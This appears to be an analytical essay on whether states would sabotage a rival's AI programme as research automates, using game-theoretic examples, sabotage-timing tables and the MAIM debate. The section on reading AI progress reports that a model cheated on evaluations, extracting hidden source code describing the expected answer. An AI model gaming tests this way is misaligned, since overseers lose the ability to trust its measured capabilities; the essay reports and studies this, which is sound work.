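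In every row, though, the laggard is still exactly three months behind. If an attack stopped the leader completely for three months, the laggard would catch up, however large the gap in efficiency had become. But the leader could put itself out of reach by using its advantage during those months. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the only state with superintelligence could speed up all its later military innovation. If that let it block an attack, or threaten retaliation that no rival would risk, reaching the milestone first would in effect win the race.

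Disruption might not stop working so quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to speed up first in narrow abilities, such as writing code and finding more efficient algorithms, where a computer can check the results. A leader could then have a large and growing lead in AI research but still be no better at defending a power station, so a rival could still disrupt it.

### What a rival could still disrupt

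Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. A leader in that position could keep accelerating without more chips, but it would still need the ones it has. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also notes that AI systems that improve themselves with little human direction may still depend on human infrastructure.

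AI progress is harder to destroy than a reactor because AI models are files that can be copied. Bombing a reactor removes years of work, but a leader that keeps copies of its models, code and results at several sites loses little if one site burns down. Copies can't replace what the staff know, and they are useless without chips to run them. They also give a laggard more places to steal from, and theft would help it catch up without setting the leader back. But a leader with good copies is nearly immune to setbacks, so sabotage can mostly just slow it down. As an earlier section showed, slowdowns work best when they start early.

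Acceleration makes this much more pronounced. Suppose r is 2, the first doubling takes four months, and the leader finishes after ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement. An attack destroys half the leader's chips, which it can't replace, but leaves its software intact. Its research then goes half as fast as it otherwise would.

| Doublings the leader has made | Months left without an attack | Months left after losing half its chips |
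|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 26.5 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |

The same attack delays the leader by more than a year at the start, but by little more than a month after six doublings. A laggard three months behind needs a delay of at least three months to catch up, so it must attack at least three months before the finish. Three months before the finish, the leader has made only four of the ten doublings, whereas with r at 1 it would have made more than nine. So a laggard that judges the leader by how much progress remains will tend to attack too late if progress is accelerating.

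If the leader hardens its equipment, by protecting it or spreading it out, the laggard has to attack earlier for the attack to be useful. Destroying a share f of the chips delays the leader by f/(1 − f) times the period it has left. If an attack can destroy only a quarter of the chips, a laggard three months behind can no longer catch up by attacking once the leader is nine months from the finish, after a single doubling. If an attack could destroy 90% of them, the laggard could wait until ten days before the finish. Replacing the chips quickly also protects the leader. If it lost half of them but could replace them within four months, the attack would delay it by at most two months, which is not enough to make up a three-month lead.

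Leaders have good reasons to invest in such protection. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that securing AI systems becomes much more important once they can build their own successors. Eth and Davidson want companies to be able to withstand hackers working for powerful states before software progress passes an agreed speed. The AI-driven surveillance mentioned earlier may help. But automation leaves fewer people who understand the research in detail, and they may not notice that someone has made it slower or less reliable.

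A rival may be able to hold back the leader without destroying anything if capability depends on having more chips as well as better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is algorithm quality and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further adds nothing until T grows too. They say research by Gundlach and colleagues has shown that algorithmic progress in AI has mostly helped systems trained at large scale. If that continues, blocking the leader's next data centre could stall the leader just when its research is going fastest.

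Ordinary politics might stall the leader even without sabotage. Local opposition ended at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from The Economist. A laggard that expects this to happen again has less reason to risk an attack. The Decoder reported that Anthropic considers shortages of energy or chips unlikely to stall progress, because it sees no sign of the trend flattening.

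### Time to notice and decide

A laggard also has to find out what is happening and agree on a response, and neither gets faster just because AI research does. In the example with half the chips, the laggard must strike when the leader has three months left. If noticing the acceleration and deciding to attack takes another three and a half months, the laggard has to see the first signs when the leader has doubled its software's efficiency only about twice since automating its research. That fourfold gain might look like the progress of an ordinary good year.

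*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates how badly governments might cope by imagining the past century's events squeezed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if the American side had had to decide within a day, it would probably have chosen a much riskier course. Good AI advisers could help, but the paper predicts that human brains and institutional timetables will remain a bottleneck. For example, in 2020 the US regulator held a key meeting on approving Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly because it had to announce such meetings 15 days in advance.

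A government could save time by deciding beforehand what it would treat as a reason to attack, which is part of the thinking behind MAIM. But it would then have to act on whatever evidence it had when progress crossed that line, with less time to discover that the evidence was wrong. A leader whose r is 0.7 would look much like one whose r is 2 for the first few months, because the first doubling takes equally long in both cases. The second doubling takes 5.4 months if r is 0.7 and 2.8 months if r is 2.

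Automation may also make intelligence about AI companies harder to collect. A government can learn something from how many researchers a company hires or what they publish, but an automated laboratory could multiply its research effort without hiring anyone. Eth and Davidson note that rules based on counting chips would miss progress made entirely in software. They suggest measuring software progress inside the companies and reporting it to trusted outsiders, like the embedded evaluators described earlier.

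### How far automation has got

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company found that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI led or collaborated closely with people in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no area in which AI worked without human involvement. About 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

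The increase is very fast, but it measures how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work gets done. If AI did four fifths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would go only five times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this is already a problem at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that the people who review it have become the bottleneck. A chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows a similar increase at OpenAI, where the typical researcher's use of coding agents rose from about $150 a day in June to about $600 by late August, but higher spending isn't evidence of better results.

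Results from direct tests are less impressive. METR used a public contest in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 improvements, the contestants had made training 33 times as fast, and METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue from there. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder, though $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%. METR stresses that its estimate for people is very uncertain.

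Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps harvest apples but picks only the low-hanging ones. If the comparison is right, the first months of automation could bring a burst of easy improvements that soon runs out. A trailing competitor that mistook this burst for an intelligence explosion might attack a leader that was about to slow down anyway.

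### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback directly using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into a single score. Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points. With a return to research of 1, progress sustains itself if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort, or roughly 15% more effort for each point.

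They estimate the real figure has been about 9%. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive, and the company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when AI's effect on productivity was close to zero. Quadrupling is two doublings, so research effort has doubled about every eight points instead of every 4.5. The feedback is therefore a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

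The fourfold figure is probably too high, because the engineers were judging their own work and because labour is only part of what research requires. But a recent speed-up may not show in an average over 16 points. If productivity hadn't risen at all over the first eight points and had then quadrupled over the last eight, it would now be doubling every four points, which is enough. The published data don't rule this out, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been growing.

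The return to research could also have changed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before but algorithms are not improving much faster, the return is below 1 and the feedback has to be stronger to make up for it.

In a METR note (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasts also vary widely. In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would triple its pace by 2029. The median among forecasters with strong records was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build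 its own successor.

### How far behind the laggards are

The leading companies' public models are close in performance. The AI Index from Stanford's AI institute, HAI (2026), reports ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The last column shows the share of votes each model would be expected to win against the top model, given its rating.

| Company | Rating, March 2026 | Expected share of votes against the leader |
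|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | |
| xAI | 1,495 | 49% |
| Google | 1,494 | 49% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 47% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 42% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 39% |

The gap between American and Chinese companies is small on this measure. The best model that anyone can download was 3.3% behind the best private one, though that was up from 0.5% in August 2024.

These ratings are a poor guide to the race for automated research. They depend on what people like in an answer, leave out unreleased models, and don't measure the gap in months. Companies whose models have nearly equal ratings could have very different numbers of chips, and the one with more chips could run many more AI researchers once it had automated the work.

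How late an attack can still be useful depends heavily on how many months behind the laggard is. In the example with r at 2 and half the chips destroyed, a laggard one month behind could wait until a month before the finish, when the leader had made more than six of its ten doublings. This is close to the earlier result that a nearby laggard does best to wait to attack. A laggard a year behind would have to attack within about five weeks of the leader automating its research, when it would probably still be unsure whether the leader had done so.

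## What if nobody knows where the decisive threshold lies?

A laggard can wait for the leader's last step only if it knows which step is the last. Otherwise, the best time to strike depends on how the chance that the next step crosses the threshold changes as the leader advances. If that chance rises with every step, the laggard should usually strike some way before the threshold, but if it stays the same or falls, the laggard should strike at once or never. AI progress is also so hard to measure that outsiders can misjudge a leader's position by more than a year, which makes mistimed strikes likely.

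### When any step could be decisive

In an original example, a laggard watches a leader advance one step at a time. If the leader crosses the decisive threshold, the laggard loses 100. If the laggard strikes before then, it loses 20 and the leader is stopped for good. At each step there is also a 30% chance that the leader stalls for good, which would make a strike unnecessary.

Let h be the leader's chance of crossing the threshold at the next step. If the laggard waits one step and then strikes, it loses 100 if the leader crosses, nothing if the leader stalls, and 20 otherwise. Its average loss is 100h + 20(0.7 − h), which is less than the 20 it would lose by striking immediately when h is below 7.5%. More generally, waiting is better when h(L − c) is less than sc, where L is the loss from a crossing, c is the cost of a strike and s is the chance of a stall.

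Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be any of the next 20 steps. The chance that the next step is the threshold starts at 5% and rises with each step that isn't, because fewer candidates remain. By the eighth step it is 1 in 13, or 7.7%, so the laggard strikes after seven steps. The threshold is then still seven steps away on average. A laggard that knew where the threshold was would have waited until just before it.

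| Cost of a strike | Hazard above which striking pays | When the laggard strikes | Average distance to the threshold by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | At once | 10.5 steps |
| 20 | 7.5% | After 7 steps | 7 steps |
| 30 | 12.9% | After 13 steps | 4 steps |
| 40 | 20% | After 16 steps | 2.5 steps |

At a cost of 20, the laggard carries out its planned strike in only about 4% of races, because the leader stalls within the first seven steps 81% of the time and crosses the threshold 15% of the time. The laggard's average loss is 15.6, compared with 20 if it struck at the start.

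The result depends heavily on the chance that the leader stalls. If it is below 20% per step, the laggard should sabotage the leader immediately, because waiting is too unlikely to make sabotage unnecessary. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) cites independent experts whose median dates for automated AI research range from 2028 to 2033. That range spans about 20 quarters, but a 30% chance of stalling every quarter seems far too high for a leading AI company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. A rival that accepted METR's conclusion would have less reason to wait.

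If the hazard is the same at every step, a laggard that waits and survives faces the same choice again. It should therefore strike at once if the hazard is above 7.5% and never if it is below.

The danger of sabotage can also shrink over time, leaving a laggard most dangerous when it first becomes alarmed. Suppose the laggard believes the leader's chance of crossing the threshold is the same at every step, and is equally likely to be 20% or 2%. It should strike at once. But if something delays the strike and the leader takes two steps without crossing, the lower figure becomes more likely than the higher one, and a strike is no longer worthwhile.

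### Advance without a threshold

Perhaps no single step is decisive. Suppose the leader takes 20 steps and the laggard loses 5 from each, so its total loss is again 100. A strike would set the laggard back 20 and undo only one step, saving it 5. The laggard therefore never strikes, even though it ends up losing as much as if the leader had crossed a threshold. Strategists call it salami tactics when one side gets what it wants through a series of steps, each too small for the other side to fight over.

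If a strike could stop the leader permanently, the laggard should strike before the first step, when it can still save the whole 100. After 16 steps it can save only 20, which is too little to justify a strike. So a late strike makes no sense in either case. But delay is still tempting, because the laggard never loses more than 5 by waiting one more step.

AI may well advance without an obvious threshold. Even an intelligence explosion would follow a smooth curve. People could reasonably disagree about which doubling of software efficiency was decisive, and a government might not recognise it until years later.

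### Racing without knowing who is ahead

The main formal study of how information affects such races is about safety rather than sabotage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model two states competing to build a powerful technology. Each can go faster by cutting back on safety, which makes a disaster more likely if it wins. A disaster would hurt both equally.

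The winner depends on luck and on each state's performance, which is its capability minus the safety it chooses. Emery-Xu and colleagues call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory very likely. At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.5 gives a state a 62% chance of winning, and at 6 it gives a 95% chance. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state improves its odds more by choosing less safety.

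One account links decisiveness to how well states understand what success requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast how long a bomb would take. By 1944 its bomb project was using 0.4% of the country's GDP.

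The model compares three levels of knowledge. If states don't know their own capability, the race is never more dangerous than if each knows only its own. A state that can't tell whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners on safety will help, so it mostly doesn't cut them. Making both capabilities public can make the race more or less dangerous, because the states may find they are far apart and relax, or find they are close and stop caring about safety.

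Emery-Xu and colleagues give exact results for the extreme case in which the more capable state is certain to win. If losing destroys 90% of the prize's value to the loser, the chance of disaster is 67% when the gap in capability is 0.3, 33% when it is 0.6, and zero when it is 0.9 or more. In one of their less extreme examples, public information is the more dangerous kind only when decisiveness is above about 6.

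States in the model can't attack each other, but the same rule for winning can be used to estimate roughly how much sabotage would help. Suppose an attack lowers the rival's performance by 0.1. At a decisiveness of 1, it raises the attacker's chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points if the two are level, and by 2 if the attacker is a full point behind in performance. At a decisiveness of 6, the gains are about 15 and 0.2 percentage points. Sabotage therefore helps any attacker only a little while nobody understands what success requires, but once everybody does, it helps an attacker close to its rival a lot and a distant one almost not at all. These estimates leave out any change in safety after the attack.

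### Rushing instead of striking

A laggard that fears the leader is about to win may also deploy its own technology early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, described earlier for its comparison with nuclear war, explains why it might do so even when the likely result is bad for everyone.

Suppose deploying an AI system costs 10, the system stays under control 80% of the time, and otherwise a disaster causes each side a loss of 100. If a player expects its rival to deploy immediately, it faces an average loss of 20 from disaster whether or not it deploys, so it deploys if the prize is worth more than 12.5. But deploying is better than nobody deploying only if the prize is worth more than 37.5. The paper calls the range between these figures the "suicide region", because both players deploy there and both can expect to lose. If the disaster causes a loss of 200, the upper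 limit rises to 62.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring either player.

A player that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's is even more willing to deploy. If it estimates the rival's chance of keeping control at 75%, it deploys for any prize above 6.25.

The argument relies on each player expecting the other to deploy right away. The paper accepts that a player could take its time if it knew its rival was years from being ready. It argues that reliable monitoring would calm the early part of a race but cause a "breakout" near the end, when a laggard that sees its rival about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. The paper argues this only informally, because players in its model always know how far the other has got.

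Not every laggard would do this. In a related model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back from risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A laggard with nothing ready to deploy can only resort to sabotage, and earlier sections showed that a distant laggard usually gains little from sabotage.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes guaranteeing the loser part of the prize as a remedy. With the figures above, a 40% share would stop either player from deploying until the prize was worth 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits them jointly. Sharing would also make strikes rarer. In the 20-step example, cutting the laggard's loss from 100 to 60 makes it wait 14 steps instead of seven before striking.

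### Why AI progress is hard to read

All these calculations require an estimate of how far the leader has got. METR's time horizon, a widely used measure, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

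| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure is about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Time horizons have been doubling about every four months, so the choice of scoring rule alone makes a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress. METR considers none of the figures robust, but it judged from other tests and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors and could not fully automate AI research.

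The software around a model can matter as much as the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. A saboteur would care more about the higher score, but ARC Prize considers both valid because the lower one allows a fair comparison between companies and the higher one shows what the model can do with its developer's own tools.

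Observers can also underestimate a competitor. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when run with OpenAI's own software. Until then, anyone relying on the public ranking would have badly underestimated the model.

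Outsiders also can't see the models that matter most. METR's inside study found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate included unreleased models. The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could have argued that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

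METR's own range for the speed-up, allowing for other uncertainties, was 1.3 to 3 times. A milestone two years away at the old pace would be about 18 months away at the low end and eight months away at the high end. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who had seen it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster.

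Others think the tests greatly exaggerate progress. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from OpenAI and Google data that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than in tests, and that the gap is growing. Naam had almost no comparable data from Anthropic. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a METR exercise in which models designed new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the tests useful.

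These findings don't necessarily conflict. AI can speed up research a good deal by doing the parts that a computer can check, while people still choose what to work on. But a rival government would have to decide whether AI's lack of judgement was a lasting obstacle or the final gap to close before the threshold, and even the people running the tests don't know. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are also "getting harder to measure".

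### False alarms and missed signals

A noisy warning can cause a strike that would not otherwise have happened. In the example where striking means a loss of 20 for the laggard, suppose the hazard is a constant 3%. Without warnings, the laggard never strikes, and the leader crosses the threshold in 9% of races. Now suppose the laggard gets a warning before 90% of crossings, but also before 10% of all other steps. After a warning the hazard is 22%, so the laggard strikes. It strikes in 31% of races, more than three times as often as the leader would have crossed. Striking after a warning is still rational, because it reduces the laggard's average loss from 9.1 to 7.

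If warnings came before only half of the crossings, the hazard after a warning would be 13%. The laggard should then ignore the warning, even though 13% is well above the earlier limit of 7.5%. That limit assumed that the danger would be just as great at the next step, but here the danger will probably have passed by then.

The missile race of the 1950s is a real example of a false alarm. Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that Khrushchev expected a large apparent lead to discourage the Americans, but that they raced because he never proved the lead was real. The United States responded to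 the false alarm by building missiles rather than attacking, which suggests that false alarms may lead to racing more often than to sabotage.

States miss signals as well. The United States underestimated the Soviet space programme until the launch of Sputnik in October 1957. South Africa secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, so its rivals did not learn how far behind they were. A laggard surprised like this may overreact the next time. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, suspicion alone can be enough to prompt an attack.

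Misleading news about AI spreads easily. After GPT-6 Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the two scores came from different software, and admits that TNW's launch coverage made the same comparison. With the same software, the new model scored 62.7%, still eight times the old model's score. An intelligence agency would probably notice that the software differed, but a head of government reading the news might not.

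Even rivals who agree on the facts can misjudge each other's intentions. AI Prospects' *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that what one side considers reasonable hedging may look like aggression to the other. A leader might move its data centres to better protected sites only to guard against theft, but a laggard could read the move as preparation for the final step.

### Staying just below the line

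A laggard can announce a line and threaten to strike if the leader crosses it, which gives the leader a reason to stop just short. Suppose the leader gains 5 from each step and would lose 60 from a strike. If it knows that the tenth step will provoke a strike, it takes nine. If it knows only that the line is equally likely to be at any of the next ten steps, it doesn't move at all, because the first step carries an expected loss of 6 and a gain of only 5.

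A vague line can therefore restrain a leader more than a clear one. But the leader may cross it by accident, and may doubt that the laggard has drawn any line. The example also assumes that both sides can tell when the leader has crossed it.

Anthropic's reports show how hard it can be to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that in the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the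 company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This threshold was part of Anthropic's own safety policy, and there is no evidence that the company held back its research to stay under it. But a government that had promised to strike at a factor of two could not have told from these figures whether to act. It would need more precise information than the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models, which only need to know whether a rival has stopped or broken an agreed speed limit.

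A limit on computing power is easier to check, but it may be set at the wrong level. Scher and colleagues propose an international ban on training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 needed. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. Even so, if algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it has, a run at the limit two years from now would achieve as much as one nine times larger today. A leader could therefore keep advancing without exceeding the limit. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on algorithms, which inspectors would have to enforce partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

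## Would governments strike a rival's AI programme before the milestone?

An open attack on a rival's AI programme looks unlikely, because it could start a war between nuclear powers and might only delay the rival. Covert disruption seems more plausible, and it would probably begin well before the milestone. Under MAIM, the best-known proposal, states would reserve the most severe sabotage for a rival that starts to automate its AI research. Critics doubt that a government could recognise that moment, stop the rival by attacking, or accept the risk of retaliation. There is no publicly documented case of one state or company sabotaging another's frontier AI programme, so the evidence consists of arguments, models and war games.

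### What MAIM expects states to do

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. The rival could use the AI to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Because either outcome threatens its survival, the state would rather disrupt the project than wait. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they expect this to become the default relationship between major powers as governments notice the danger.

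*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe responses to a rival's AI programme. The ladder runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks, and ends with wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. MIRI thinks escalating gradually would give the rival chances to back down and show the attacker whether the milder steps are enough.

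The clearest trigger is fully automated AI research, which the proposal calls an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs doing the research. An appendix also lists advanced cyberattack and expert-level virology as critical capabilities.

Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAIM relies on preemption, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. Under MAIM, a state disrupts a rival's project because the project is dangerous, even if no one has attacked that state. They compare this to American efforts to keep Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. They also want states to apply mild pressure as their concern grows, so some sabotage could come long before a recursion.

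Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that it isn't obvious whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. A defender of MAIM replied below their essay that it is both, arguing that states already have the means and the motive to cripple each other's AI projects, and that they should keep it that way, for example by not hiding or fortifying their data centres. But if the threat lasts only as long as governments choose to remain vulnerable, MAIM is a weaker forecast than it first appears.

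### Is automated research too late a trigger?

MIRI objects that a state that waits for automated research before it reacts would be acting as late as possible. It argues that little would separate AI that writes software by itself, which is acceptable, from AI that could give its owner a decisive advantage. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion, in which AI improves AI, could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it.

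The earlier example of accelerating research shows why this disagreement matters. The leader took about 13 months to finish, so a laggard three months behind could catch up by destroying half the leader's chips at any point in the first ten months. But if the first doubling of efficiency took a week instead of four months, the whole process would take about three weeks. Halving the leader's speed would then delay the leader by at most three weeks, so the laggard could not catch up even by striking on the first day.

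MIRI would therefore move the trigger much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can see these more easily and would have more time to respond. MIRI accepts that the world would then wait longer for other benefits of advanced AI. An early trigger probably also makes the threat harder to believe, because few governments would risk a war over a building that might only run ordinary online services.

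*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), an AI Frontiers essay by Jason Ross Arnold, gives an example of how a government could misjudge a rival's progress. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

Under MAIM, inspections are meant to prevent errors like this, and the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state can't threaten to punish violations that it can't detect without inspectors. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can begin with ordinary espionage, since most AI laboratories have poor security, and add inspections later. This seems reasonable for the early stages, but it depends on security staying poor as the stakes rise.

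Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that there will be a decisive moment at all. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields well before others. Many of its benefits would take years to appear, because people would still have to test discoveries and build factories. Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that states can't base their security on the hope that automated research will achieve little. That is a good reason to prepare, but a government needs stronger grounds to attack.

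### Would a leader stop if threatened?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary published within weeks of the MAIM proposal, questions whether the threat of attack would deter anyone. A leader that gives in loses its programme, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack. So it has little reason to stop, since the attack might fail or never come.

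Suppose finishing is worth 100 to the leader, the remaining work costs 5, and sabotage would stop the programme 90% of the time. The leader expects to gain 5 by carrying on (10% of 100, minus 5) and nothing by stopping, so it carries on. It would stop only if sabotage worked more than 95% of the time.

The threat becomes stronger if the attacker also damages something else that the leader values. If sabotage works 90% of the time, extra damage worth 6 is enough to make the leader stop, but if it works half the time, the extra damage has to exceed 90, almost as much as the prize. MIRI also concludes that MAIM would have to rely on punishment, because it thinks sabotage would usually delay an AI programme rather than end it. It thinks punishment is more likely to lead to war.

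Hendrycks and Khoja have a good reply to part of this. They want states to tie the threat to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, so that the leader has options besides giving up. In the example, the leader would switch to any safer route worth more than 5 to it. They add that a leader determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research, and that its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions.

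Rehman and colleagues add that a leader could block the attack if it reached superintelligence first. The threat therefore also gives the leader a reason to hurry.

A threat that fails to deter can still lead to sabotage. If the leader ignores the threat, the laggard has to carry it out or back down, and it still has the same reasons to delay the leader. So even if critics are right that MAIM wouldn't keep the peace, states might still sabotage each other's AI programmes. Hendrycks and Khoja want only to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can verify each other's restraint. MAIM therefore doesn't depend on stopping AI progress for good, which is implausible according to *Against racing to AGI*.

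### Would a laggard take the risk?

Wildeford and Delaney think threats of retaliation could deter sabotage. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous than a cyberattack.

Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American warnings to argue the opposite. They note that no rival has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly what would provoke a nuclear response. Vague threats, they argue, can therefore work. But the threat in their example protects the country that a saboteur would attack. If it also covers data centres, it deters the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

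They also argue that MAIM can work even when nobody can prove who carried out an attack, because the deterrent is the fear of losing the project. A saboteur that expects to stay hidden also has less to fear from retaliation. In his essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller says that a large physical strike would be obvious, but that cyberattacks and other covert acts might not be, which makes them hard to deter with threats of punishment. If states do sabotage each other's AI, they will therefore probably prefer covert means.

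Success is uncertain too. Rehman and colleagues say that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the most advanced AI work depends on fragile supply chains and a few enormous data centres that are hard to hide or put underground. Both can be right, since a state may be able to delay the leading project for months but not destroy the industry behind it.

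The next table combines these considerations. It assumes that a government would lose 100 units if the rival gained dominance and 400 if war broke out. The last column is the chance that the rival would gain dominance, times the chance that a strike would prevent it, times 100/400. A government gains from striking only if it thinks the risk of war is below that figure.

| State of the rival's programme | Chance that it brings dominance if left alone | Chance that a strike prevents this | Highest acceptable risk of war |
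|---|---|---|---|
| Early, exposed | 20% | 80% | 4% |
| Halfway, exposed | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Near the milestone, exposed | 80% | 80% | 16% |
| Near the milestone, well protected | 80% | 20% | 4% |

The trailing government becomes more willing to take risks as the milestone approaches, but only if a strike would still work. If the leader protects its programme well, a last-minute strike is no more attractive than one at the start.

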